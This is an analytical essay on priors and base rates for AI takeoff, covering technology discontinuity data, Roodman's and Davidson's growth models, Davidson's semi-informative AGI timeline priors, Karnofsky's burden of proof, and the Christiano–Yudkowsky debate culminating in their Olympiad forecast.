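Even where the reply works, it shows only that a jump remains unlikely. Suppose half of the technologies that jump depend on one simple idea, and only a tenth of the others do. Learning that AI depends on one would then have a likelihood ratio of 5. It would raise a starting probability of 3% to about 13%, which is still low but more than four times as high. Two or three such properties could together raise the probability much further if they were independent, but AI Impacts judged them one at a time.

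### Which rate sets the burden?

When AI Impacts called the base rate extremely low in 2018, it had verified about five jumps of more than ten years. Two years later it had 88, produced by 63 events. Grace wrote then that jumps seemed more common than she had thought, though still not very common. She had inferred that few existed because good examples were hard to find, but later decided that the search had not been very effective.

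The finished data yield several possible starting probabilities. The last column of the table below gives the likelihood ratio needed to raise each one to 50%.

| Way of counting large robust jumps | Starting probability | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| Per year (0.1% for an average record), over 30 years | 3% | 32 |
| Share of Sempere's technologies, after his adjustment | 8% | 12 |
| Share of all progress that came in such jumps | 14% | 6 |
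| Share of records with at least one | 32% | 2 |

They differ so much because they measure different things. The 32% covers a jump at any time in the part of a record that the researchers studied. That is too broad for most arguments about AI, which concern a jump near human-level ability, not one decades earlier. The yearly rate is for a set period, but some records include thousands of years in which almost nothing happened, and AI can make more progress in one year than building heights did in a millennium.

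The share of progress that came in jumps fits the question best. On average, large robust jumps made up 14% of the progress in a record, so if transformative AI is a particular level on some scale, there is about a 14% chance that such a jump carries AI past it. The selection of cases inflates this figure, as it does the first and last rows of the table. But all four rows count only jumps worth a century or more of progress, and a much smaller jump would matter in AI.

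The evidence on whether sudden jumps are more common in important technologies is informal and mixed. Nuclear weapons and penicillin were both important, but the researchers found a huge jump for nuclear weapons and none for penicillin. AI Impacts knew of no general tendency for important technologies to begin with larger jumps.

In his first comments on the AGI page, copied into the LessWrong thread *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, Yudkowsky said it had raised the level of the debate. But he found it hard to tell when it was using past technology to learn how progress responds to effort, and when it was simply putting AI in a reference class to "demand big proof burdens". The numbers in the table belong to the second kind of argument. They contain no information about causes, and evidence about how AI research works could quickly outweigh a ratio of 6, though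 it would have to be much stronger to outweigh 32.

### Who picks the measure?

For a 140-character message, the first transatlantic telegraph was more than 2,000 years ahead of the previous trend. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so ships were still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words, and the time to send those messages across the Atlantic did not suddenly fall.

People who look for smooth progress can also choose the measure that shows it. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates Yudkowsky's complaint with an AI whose IQ triples every year, in a world that can measure IQ only vaguely. The jump from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the jump from 66 to 200 transforms society. Historians who later found the right scale would draw a smooth curve, but nobody could have used it as a warning beforehand. A fair test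 would use a measure that is fixed before the data come in and that matters to the forecasters.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in the same thread that "discontinuity" was usually a misreading of his view. He expects different teams to build AI in different ways, and some of the new systems to improve extremely steeply when they first start to work. He says Google's search engine improved that way as it went from not working to working a little. Grace replied that she usually uses "discontinuity" to mean that one system does much better than the one before it. She thinks a leap during training matters only if it leads to such a gap between systems.

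Another commenter pointed out that developers do not release a new system every day, so if progress is fast, two projects a couple of months apart might differ enormously even without a sudden jump. If ability doubled every two weeks, a project two months behind would have about a twentieth of the leader's ability.

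## Long-run economic growth and the short history of AI as starting points

The 38 technology records give a starting probability for a sudden jump. In 2020 and 2021, researchers at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) looked for starting probabilities for the other two claims, that transformative AI arrives soon and that growth becomes very fast. They used evidence that requires almost no knowledge of AI, namely the growth of world output since farming began and the effort people have already put into building AI. Karnofsky, then the organization's co-chief executive, argued from their results that forecasts of transformative AI this century do not carry an enormous burden of proof.

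### Twelve thousand years in one equation

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, starts with a world output of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, which is four million people living on about $400 a year each. His series ends with $73.6 trillion in 2019, also in 1990 dollars. The growth rate rose over that time, so Roodman lets it depend on the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is world output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of the economy. Growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is above zero, in which case output would reach infinity in a finite time. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so the growth rate becomes almost 1.5 times as high each time the economy doubles.

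In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to two thousand years of world population. Apparently as a joke, they gave Friday, November 13, 2026 as the date when the population would become infinite. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Roodman added randomness to the curve because a plague or a war changes the size of the economy from which all later growth starts. He simulated thousands of alternative histories with mathematics that financial economists use to price stock options. In an early batch of twenty, one economy exploded by 3000 BC and others still hadn't by AD 5000. Most of the real data points fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

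Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable. But when he started the simulations from 2019, the median date for it was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance that it never happens was about 1 in 10^69. The curve speeds up continuously, without a sudden jump. Roodman does not believe in infinite output. His equations assume that inventions spread instantly, and with realistic delays output would become very large but stay finite. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than it looks, and that AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion.

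Economic theory gives a reason why an economy might grow faster as it gets larger. Suppose an economy has one unit each of technology, workers, machines and skills, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to add one unit to every input. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, much as building a second copy of every factory would. Doubling technology doubles output again, because everyone can use the same idea at once. Output is now 4, so the economy can add four units to each input in the next generation. The inputs triple from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. In the generation after that, output rises 49-fold.

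Standard growth models avoid this result by assuming that technology and population grow at fixed rates, regardless of output. Steady growth is therefore an assumption of those models, and Roodman knows of no equally simple theory that explains it.

### Two records, opposite starting points

His colleague Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked how likely the world economy is to grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. The answer depends heavily on which historical record one extrapolates.

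| | Steady record | Accelerating record |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Income per person in the richest economies | Total world output |
| Period | 150 years | 10,000 years |
| Pattern | About 2% growth a year | Growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% soon after 1900 |
| If the pattern continues | World growth a little above 2% until 2100 | Growth above 30% within a few decades |

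We need strong evidence to believe in 30% growth if we start from the steady record, but to doubt it if we start from the longer, accelerating record. Davidson gives some weight to both. He trusts the steady record more for the near future because its data are recent and better, but he gives the accelerating record more weight the further ahead he looks.

Extrapolating from the longer record would already have produced one wrong forecast. The growth rate took about 6,400 years to rise tenfold the first time and about 500 years the second time, roughly a thirteenth as long. If the time had shrunk by the same ratio again, the third tenfold rise would have taken about 40 years, and the economy would have been growing by 30% a year before 1950.

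Davidson's explanation is that people began having fewer children. For most of history, more output meant more food, more food meant more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. From about 1880, families in rich countries got smaller as incomes rose, so extra output no longer produced extra inventors. AI that could replace human workers would restore the loop, because firms could spend their output on more AI workers. On this account, the record of accelerating growth can help predict what happens after such AI exists but not when it will arrive, so Roodman's 2047 is not a forecast of AI's arrival.

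The economist Michael Kremer found some evidence for the old loop by comparing five regions that had developed in isolation. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC. There are 120 ways to order five regions, so two unrelated rankings would have a 1-in-120 chance of matching. But the rankings could be related for another reason. Davidson notes that Eurasia seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia did.

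Davidson also found that the steady growth record is harder to extrapolate than it looks. Most models of constant growth produce it only if some parameter has exactly the right value. He favors the explanation that growth stayed steady because the number of researchers kept rising, which implies that growth will slow this century as population levels off. He therefore considers both stagnation and explosive growth plausible.

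The experts in the most thorough survey he could find were much more confident. Each thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average below 5% until 2100. But they saw figures only for the twentieth century, and the survey had no questions about explosive growth or AI.

### Can anyone measure growth in 5000 BC?

Ben Garfinkel traced the ancient figures to their sources for *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and found most of them extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also found almost no sign of steadily accelerating growth before the industrial revolution. A single transition around that time fits the data at least as well as a hyperbolic trend, and the best archaeological data count weakly against a hyperbolic trend.

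Small errors in population estimates can change whether growth appears to have sped up or slowed down. Suppose there were 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 200 million in AD 1 and 400 million in 1500 (only the first figure is Roodman's). The population then doubled about every 1,800 years in the first period and every 1,500 in the second, so growth sped up. If there were instead 300 million people in AD 1, the doubling times become about 1,600 and 3,600 years, so growth slowed down.

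The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted this point in a reply below the essay but didn't think it changed much. He argued that even without the doubtful figures, growth has clearly accelerated over longer periods, and also since 1500, where the data are better. He added that a series of separate growth modes, like Hanson's, has more adjustable numbers than Roodman's curve and so ought to fit better, yet it fits the period after 1500 very badly. Another commenter preferred separate modes because specific events could explain each shift. Christiano warned that adding too many such shifts leads back to continuous growth.

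The two sides were partly testing different claims. Garfinkel tested the hypothesis that the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy (B = 1). Roodman estimates B at 0.55, and a curve with that value also reaches infinity. If Garfinkel is right about the data, however, nobody can estimate B well enough to support 2047 or any other date. Growth would still have risen enormously at least once. Davidson argues that to rule out another rise, one must explain why growth increased before and why it won't again.

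### What 30% growth would take

The economist Benjamin Jones reviewed Davidson's report in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"* and thought 30% growth very unlikely. Davidson had argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise has some precedent. Jones objected that this ratio depends on the ancient growth rate, which is the least reliable number. If ancient growth was 0.03%, then growth rose 100-fold, and the same argument would make 300% growth plausible. Measured in percentage points, the past rise was about three with either ancient figure, while going from 3% to 30% would require a rise of 27 points, which nobody has ever seen.

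Davidson asked Jones to imagine an economist in 1600 who had seen growth rise from 0.03% to 0.3%. By Jones's reasoning, this economist would have wrongly dismissed the possibility of 3% growth. But Davidson chose a date when a large rise was still to come. An economist in 1910 who expected another tenfold rise would have been wrong for more than a century.

Jones also pointed out how extreme such growth would be. At 30% a year, incomes would be about 700 times as high after 25 years, whereas the average American income today is only about 100 times what a person needs to survive. He found a decade of such growth more plausible. It would multiply output by about 14, as much as 90 years of growth at 3%.

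His main objection, which Hanson had also made in 1998, was that whatever is slowest to improve holds back the rest. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois used one machine to harvest 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. But food became so cheap that farming shrank from about half of the American economy to a few percent, so further gains there add little. Similarly, self-driving cars could replace every driver without getting anyone across town faster.

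Jones and Davidson disagreed about the size of this effect. Suppose AI makes some tasks infinitely productive while people go on doing the rest exactly as before. In a standard model, output is then multiplied by

(1/h)^(σ/(1−σ))

where h is the share of tasks that people still do. The number σ, which is below 1 here, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones expected a gain of only 50% when AI takes over half of all tasks, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.37. Davidson took two-thirds as the standard value and got a fourfold gain.

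| Share of tasks people still do | Output if σ is 0.37 | Output if σ is two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 times | 4 times |
| 10% | About 4 times | 100 times |
| 1% | About 15 times | 10,000 times |

A 1.5-fold gain would sustain 30% growth for a year and a half, a fourfold gain for about five years, and a 100-fold gain for more than 17. These figures assume that the workers AI replaces stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks, the gains in the first row would double.

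*The Great Inflection?* (2023), a debate between the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher at Epoch AI, was partly about why a century of automation had not already sped up growth. In Clancy's simple model, each year machines take over 1% of research tasks and the displaced workers move to the others, but research also becomes 1% harder, so progress stays constant. Growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or reaches every task. Besiroglu agreed but expected this to happen, because firms can add computing power far more quickly than a country can train engineers.

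Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, weighed nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and a preference for goods made by humans. They found none decisive. They took regulation seriously, but thought it would have to be worldwide and lasting to prevent explosive growth. Many of the other objections lacked numbers. For example, physical limits to growth surely exist, but they are a reason to doubt 30% growth only if they would take effect before the economy reached that rate.

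They also calculated how cheap AI workers would have to be. Even with no further technological progress, their model gives growth above 30% if

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. From the price of AI chips and a rough estimate of the brain's computing power, they put the cost at $15,000. A savings rate of 20% is then enough, which is normal for a Western country. This assumes software as efficient as the brain. If an AI worker needed three times as much computing power, people would have to save 43% of output, and if it needed ten times as much, they would have to save all of it. Cheaper chips would bring these figures down again.

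In their model, growth can explode even though returns to research in the economy as a whole are low, about 0.3 in the growth law fitted to chips and crops. New ideas alone would not be enough to cause an explosion, but output also pays for more AI workers and more machines.

| Forecaster | AI that can do nearly all human work this century | Explosive growth if it arrives | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
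| Davidson | Over 30% | Over 33% | Over 10% |
| Besiroglu | 80% | 65% | 52% |
| Clancy | No figure | 10–20% | No figure |

Multiplying Besiroglu's two figures gives a probability consistent with the paper's estimate of about even odds. Clancy's doubts alone would lower that probability to between 8% and 16%. Clancy and Besiroglu also used a stricter test than Davidson, requiring growth of at least ten times the past century's rate for a decade or more.

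### A prior from years and resources

Whether growth explodes this century also depends on when AGI arrives. To estimate when it might, Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research began with a meeting at Dartmouth College. Each year this person learns only how much effort people have put into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet.

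The simplest rule for such a person is the one applied earlier to failed prophecies, a chance of 1/(n + 2) after n failures, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If each year since 1956 counts as one try, this gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the rule also implies that in 1956 the chance of success within a year was 50%, which is absurd. Davidson therefore replaces the 2 with a larger number k:

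chance of success in the next year = 1/(n + k)

The chance in the very first year is then 1/k. Davidson's central choice is k = 300, which means that in 1956 there was about an even chance of success within 300 years. By 2021 there had been about 65 failures, so the chance for the next year was 1/365. The chance of failing in all of the next 15 years is

364/365 × 365/366 × … × 378/379 = 364/379 = 96%

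because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. That leaves a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

Those failures lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/365, so decades without AGI are weak evidence that it is still far off. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have had a reason, before any research began, to expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years.

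Davidson's final estimate is higher because calendar years are a poor measure of effort. The number of AI researchers and the computing power they used were growing fast, so the next 15 years would contain a large share of all the effort ever made. He therefore repeated the calculation, counting each fixed percentage increase in total researcher-years, or in the computing power of the largest AI systems, as one try.

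| What counts as a try | Low estimate for 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| An increase in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| An increase in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

He gave each row a weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. The weighted average of the central column is 8.1%. His full calculation also allows for a later start to serious research and shifts weight away from versions that had made AGI by 2020 more likely. It still gives 8% by 2036, along with 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Calendar years alone give 10% by 2060 and 18% by 2100. The gap between the two is widest for 2036 because he expected resources to grow especially fast in the first decade.

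Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the method with diagrams. A commenter on the LessWrong version called it useless, arguing that AGI has no clear "first trial" and that nobody could give one a sensible probability. Davidson answers that the trials are only a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort AGI might take, and that research need not consist of separate trials.

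Choosing k is still difficult. Davidson set it by asking how often serious fields succeed at ambitious but feasible technologies, and how often technology transforms work and society. Both questions rely on reference classes, and someone who thinks AGI has more in common with perpetual motion would choose a far larger k. Davidson says the choice is subjective. The prior also gives only the probability that AGI first exists in a given year, which would be the same whether the previous year's best system was nearly as good or far worse.

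### Karnofsky's burden of proof

*Forecasting transformative AI* (Karnofsky, 2021) forecasts AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. A common reaction is that such forecasts are too wild to believe. Karnofsky suspects that people who react this way have some simple comparison in mind that makes the claim look very improbable, as when someone says a startup will be the next Google. Starting from Davidson's figures, we can calculate how strong Karnofsky's other evidence has to be.

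| By | Davidson's starting probability | Karnofsky's forecast | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | Over 10% | Over 1.3 |
| 2060 | 13% | About 50% | 7 |
| 2100 | 20% | About 67% | 8 |

Karnofsky needs almost no further evidence for his 2036 estimate. A ratio of 7 or 8 does require real evidence, but much less than the ratio of 99 needed to bring a 1% claim to even odds. He concludes that well-researched estimates can be credible even if they involve a lot of guesswork.

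Karnofsky has a much heavier burden of proof for his bolder claim, that this may be the most important century in history. He gives that a probability of 15% to 30%, but if humanity lasts for at least 1,000 centuries, an average century has a chance of 0.1% or less. Getting from 0.1% to his figures requires evidence that is about 180 to 430 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Karnofsky replies that this century isn't average, because the economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier ones together, and people began trying to build AI less than a century ago. Someone can reject this reply and still accept his dates for transformative AI, which don't depend on what happens over the following billion years.

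Another common comparison is with past hype about AI. *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*, an Open Philanthropy review cited by Karnofsky, found that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people often exaggerate even that peak. Afterwards few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they had learned from the earlier failure. The second boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about "expert systems", programs for narrow commercial tasks. This history differs from the one people assume when they argue that the latest forecasts should be wrong because researchers have announced human-level AI again and again.

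If this is right, taw's argument from failed prophecies has little support in AI, the field where it would matter most. There was only one wave of failed forecasts, and the forecasters shared many assumptions, so their errors were not independent. That wave is still a reason for caution, because the optimists included some of the best-known AI researchers.

Economic growth troubles Karnofsky more. If AI were about to transform the world, one would expect some sign of it in growth figures, but in 2021 growth in the richest countries was slowing. He accepts this as a reason to doubt forecasts of such a change by 2036, but not later ones, because Roodman's curve suggests that two centuries of steady growth could be a temporary pause. In *A note on historical economic growth*, a reply to Garfinkel, he calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to that curve and says his case would be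 somewhat weaker without it.

Karnofsky discloses that three of the analyses he relies on for growth and dates come from his own organization. Roodman's curve and Davidson's growth report also use the same data for ancient times, so they aren't independent of each other as evidence.

### The forecasts in late 2026

Von Foerster's date for infinite population passed on November 13, 2026. Output growth is also well below Roodman's forecast. On the smooth version of his curve, the growth rate in year t is 1/(0.55 × (2047 − t)), or more than 8% in 2025. SUFE Academic Newsletter's *Global economic resilience masks an uneven growth outlook* (2026) reports actual growth of about 2.7% that year and forecasts roughly the same through 2027. If growth restarts from 2.7% and follows the same law, it reaches 30% around 2086 instead of the early 2040s.

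AI could still bring that date forward, since Davidson expects the old feedback loop to return only once AI can replace workers. In 2021 he thought explosive growth was unlikely for about twenty years because economic data showed no sign of it. The growth rate would have to double about every four and a half years to go from 2.7% in 2027 to 30% in 2043, the median date in Roodman's model.

The prior for AGI by 2036 has also fallen, from 4% in 2021 to 2.6% now. Counting calendar years with k = 300, about 70 years have passed without AGI and ten remain, so the chance is 10/379. Almost all of the drop comes from having fewer years left, because the chance for any single year has only fallen from 1/365 to 1/370. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 4 would raise 2.6% to the 10% that Karnofsky defended, and a ratio of 37 would raise it to 50%. That evidence would have to come from AI itself,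 since the prior leaves out what people have learned about AI's capabilities.

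## Human evolution and the Olympiad forecast: Christiano and Yudkowsky

Davidson's prior also leaves out human evolution, in which intelligence has already transformed the world once. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about seven million years ago, but only humans went on to build cities and nuclear weapons. People who expect a sudden jump in AI cite this case more than any other. Yudkowsky relied on it heavily in his arguments with Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback who became the best-known defender of gradual progress.

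### From chimpanzees to humans

The argument depends on how little seems to have changed between chimpanzees and humans. Astral Codex Ten points out that chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have had little more effect on the world than monkeys, but humans took it over. If AI developers keep enlarging their systems by a steady factor, most enlargements may bring modest gains before one brings an enormous gain.

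The change was also quick by evolutionary standards. Seven million years is 1.4% of the 500 million years since complex animals became common, and the same share of the history of AI research is one year. If AI kept the same proportions, it would go from chimpanzee-level ability, which would add almost nothing to the economy, to human-level ability in only a year. Astral Codex Ten admits that this comparison is forced, since AI need not keep the same proportions as evolution.

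Christiano answered in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, that natural selection did not primarily reward chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. When nobody is trying to improve an ability, a simple change that would improve it enormously can go unused for a long time. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so they will look for such changes and adopt each one as soon as they can. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs better and better products but sells almost none because it forgot to set up a sales department. When someone finally hires a sales team, the company sells millions.

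AI Impacts similarly replies, on its page about AGI, that evolution was not optimizing for the activities humans excel at. It was optimizing for short-term physical and social success, and by that measure humans are not so obviously far ahead of other animals. In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), a summary of his essay, Christiano adds that evolution cannot plan. It would not have made chimpanzees better at science even if science would eventually have helped them survive, whereas a company can pay for an ability years before it becomes profitable.

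Christiano also argued that his explanation limits how much the human case can prove. Suppose that progress in intelligence is normally smooth when someone is trying to improve it. If his explanation is right, evolution would still have produced a jump. The probability of seeing that jump in a world of smooth progress is therefore at least the probability of his explanation, which gives

likelihood ratio for "intelligence is unusually jumpy" ≤ 1 / (probability of Christiano's explanation)

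The table applies this limit to a starting probability of 14%, the share of past technological progress that came in large jumps.

| Probability of Christiano's explanation | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Highest probability of a jump after the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 | 17% |
| 50% | 2 | 25% |
| 10% | 10 | 62% |

Yudkowsky replied that theories which explain away the few awkward cases often don't deserve a high probability. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's explanation, which he called the "changing selection pressures" argument. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* suggests testing it with a thought experiment in which chimpanzees face moderate selection for the beginnings of culture for 100,000 years, far less time than separates them from humans. If this would make them much better at accumulating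 culture, Christiano is right that a simple change was available that evolution hadn't made. But then it is puzzling that so many species lack it, since some culture would presumably have been useful to them.

Yudkowsky gave his main answer in September 2021, in a running commentary on the essay and a discussion with its author. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he points out that evolution did not select humans for nuclear engineering either, but for such things as chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brain could still build a reactor. He argues that evolution made this change by adding fairly few genes to an ape, so small changes to a mind can make it vastly more general, and AI researchers might come across a similar change. He agrees that AI's path should look at least somewhat different, because developers are aiming for generality.

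This is good evidence that such a design exists, but weaker evidence about what comes just before that design, which is the part Christiano disputes. He thinks a company working on the equivalent of a chimpanzee would make it as useful as possible, and that the result would look nothing like a real chimpanzee.

Another explanation for the human jump is culture. Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that we shouldn't expect AI to repeat the jump. People learn far faster than their genes change, but for most of evolutionary history, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Once our ancestors could pass on what they had learned, knowledge accumulated over generations. AI developers already train their systems on human writing and can reuse data and methods from one system to the next, so AI has no comparable barrier to overcome. If this is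 right, the human jump is better evidence of what happens when culture begins than of the returns to a slightly better brain.

### A slightly worse version first

Christiano's general argument is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, and that a slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. AI should therefore transform the world over some years before any AI could do so in weeks. Competition makes this more likely. If a company can raise money for an AI that could take over the world, another company could probably have raised half as much six months earlier for an AI that would merely earn enormous profits.

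Christiano thinks the argument has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He says he would be fairly persuaded of a jump if someone had an argument for it nearly as strong as the physics argument for the bomb. He replies similarly to several proposed causes of a jump.

| Proposed cause | Christiano's reply |
|---|---|
| AI starts to improve itself | A worse AI will improve itself too, but more slowly |
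| AI becomes "universal", able to learn anything given enough time | It will become universal while it is still too weak to transform the world |
| Powerful AI spreads through the economy much faster than today's AI | AI of intermediate power will spread at an intermediate speed |
| One huge training run produces a leap | Someone will do a slightly smaller run first |

Yudkowsky accepted that a precursor always exists but denied that it must have much effect. Nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions, and no chimpanzee has flown a tenth of the way to the Moon. His example for self-improvement was a nuclear chain reaction, where a 0.2% difference in how many new neutrons each neutron produces can decide whether the reaction stops or explodes. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, an average of 0.999 new neutrons each leaves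 almost none after 10,000 generations, while an average of 1.001 leaves about 22 million.

The chain reaction analogy leaves out the people who already improve AI. A reactor's reaction dies away just below its threshold, but human researchers keep improving AI, and a weak AI speeds up their work somewhat. Christiano expected the whole field to be moving about twice as fast by the time AI's contribution overtook theirs. The next doubling of the field's speed might take six months and the one after that three. He asked why AI would overtake people only once it could double its ability in ten seconds, rather than when doubling still took a year.

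Yudkowsky had a better objection to the assumption about competition. The Wright brothers' airplane accounted for a tiny share of the world's spending on travel, and the first reactor for a tiny share of its military research. Companies could likewise spend trillions of dollars on AI while the decisive system grew out of a neglected prototype. Christiano agreed that his view depends on the important line of research being crowded. He predicted that it would be, because the prospect of large profits attracts speculative investment.

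In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this using cheetahs as an example. Yudkowsky imagined an investor who owned the cheetah species and wanted it to run faster. This investor might have copied falcons but would have ignored humans, who could not outrun a cheetah until they built engines. General intelligence helps with speed only in large amounts. Similarly, people who want profitable robots might ignore the research that leads to AGI until it is nearly finished.

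Christiano replied that this left out the designer. Humans became faster than cheetahs very late, but they were good at breeding animals long before that, and natural selection had no way to use that skill to improve cheetahs. A robot company can use a mediocre general AI to help design its robots, and an AI company can use one to help with AI research. He expected such help to be valuable years before superintelligence. Yudkowsky said that if AIs were replacing people at designing better robots, it sounded to him as if the world was about to end or already had. This is one of their clearest disagreements, and the measured speed-up of AI research in 2026 is directly relevant to it.

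### A "slow" takeoff that is still fast

Christiano made his forecast testable by tying it to world output. He predicted a slow takeoff, meaning that output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. According to Astral Codex Ten, he still gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, in which the one-year doubling comes first.

Christiano's slow takeoff would be faster than any growth in economic history. At the 2025 growth rate of 2.7%, the world economy doubles in 26 years. The four-year doubling in his forecast requires growth of 19% a year, seven times that rate, and growth then keeps accelerating until output doubles in a year or less.

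Christiano also wrote that a slow takeoff means AI changes the world sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, counting from today. Christiano was counting back from superintelligence, and meant that AI would have large effects well before it arrived, whenever that was.

The test is a poor measure of whether progress jumps. The LessWrong post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually and still have little effect on the economy until shortly before transforming it. A comment on the post works through a case in which AI's output triples every year and adds to human output. The next table extends this case to faster growth, with human output fixed at 100.

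| AI output each year is multiplied by | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of the whole economy in the four years before |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 98% |
| 4 | 50 | 50% |
| 10 | 12.5 | 12% |

With tripling, a little ordinary growth in human output raises the 98% to a full doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. With fourfold or tenfold growth it counts as fast, even though AI's output grows exponentially at a steady rate in every row. A forecaster can therefore expect a fast takeoff by Christiano's test without expecting any discontinuity.

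Yudkowsky also distrusted the test because he thought regulators and slow institutions would keep most AI out of the economy. An AI that designed a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would add little, because getting permission to sell the vaccine takes far longer. His main forecast was that growth would stay near 5% a year until an AI killed everyone. The four-year doubling might then never come, even if AI itself had improved smoothly.

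### Looking for a prediction to disagree about

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept saying events had caught gradualists "flat-footed" without having predicted those events himself. Yudkowsky again complained that smooth curves are easy to find in hindsight. One of his examples was AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the best human Go players. It mostly used known techniques, but he said a graph of playing strength at Go would have shown a break.

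Christiano proposed to answer the complaint about hindsight by choosing the graphs beforehand. On any graph, someone who believes in gradual progress should give a higher probability to the trend continuing, so forecasts on many graphs would show who was the better forecaster. He offered to bet on almost anything in AI, but few bets resulted, because Yudkowsky also expected most trends to continue until shortly before the end. Yudkowsky thought the future was mostly hard to predict, so he spread his probabilities widely and was seldom very surprised.

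The two conversations do show what each man would have counted as evidence.

| Event | Whose view it would support |
|---|---|
| The world economy grows 10% in a year, clearly because of AI | Christiano's |
| AI speeds up AI research gradually, over years | Christiano's |
| A clever idea in a field with few researchers leads to a hugely profitable AI product | Yudkowsky's |
| AI research spending leaps from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in one year | Yudkowsky's |

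In November, Yudkowsky thought he had found a jump. A new system, EfficientZero, had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, whereas DeepMind's MuZero had trained on 200 million. He wrote that if this was true, it was "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view as applied to current AI. But MuZero had reached higher scores, and a fairer comparison put the gain at about fourfold. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold gain was not surprising. DeepMind then published similar work, so it had not fallen behind the smaller group.

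Yudkowsky conceded that Christiano had won "a Bayes point", and said he had rushed to share exciting news without allowing for how papers present their results. This is only one case, but it supports Christiano's suspicion that people who follow AI through papers and announcements see more jumps than there are.

Bets on economic growth were easy to state but hard to settle. In the comments on Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Yudkowsky listed events he thought were more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was, such as companies spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano didn't expect that before people had confronted the risk of losing control of AI. He offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was ending.

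### The Olympiad forecast

The forecast that finally emerged was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students have two days to solve six hard problems. In November 2021, Christiano gave an AI less than a 4% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard by 2025. He then looked through ten years of problems and found that four correct answers had sometimes been enough for gold, and that some problems suited machines. He raised his estimate to 8% and kept 4% as the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem.

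Yudkowsky gave a probability of at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. The forecast on the site Metaculus was about 8%, and Yudkowsky said that if someone gave him that number and he doubled it, he was making some progress. His figure was not a detailed forecast from his theory of intelligence.

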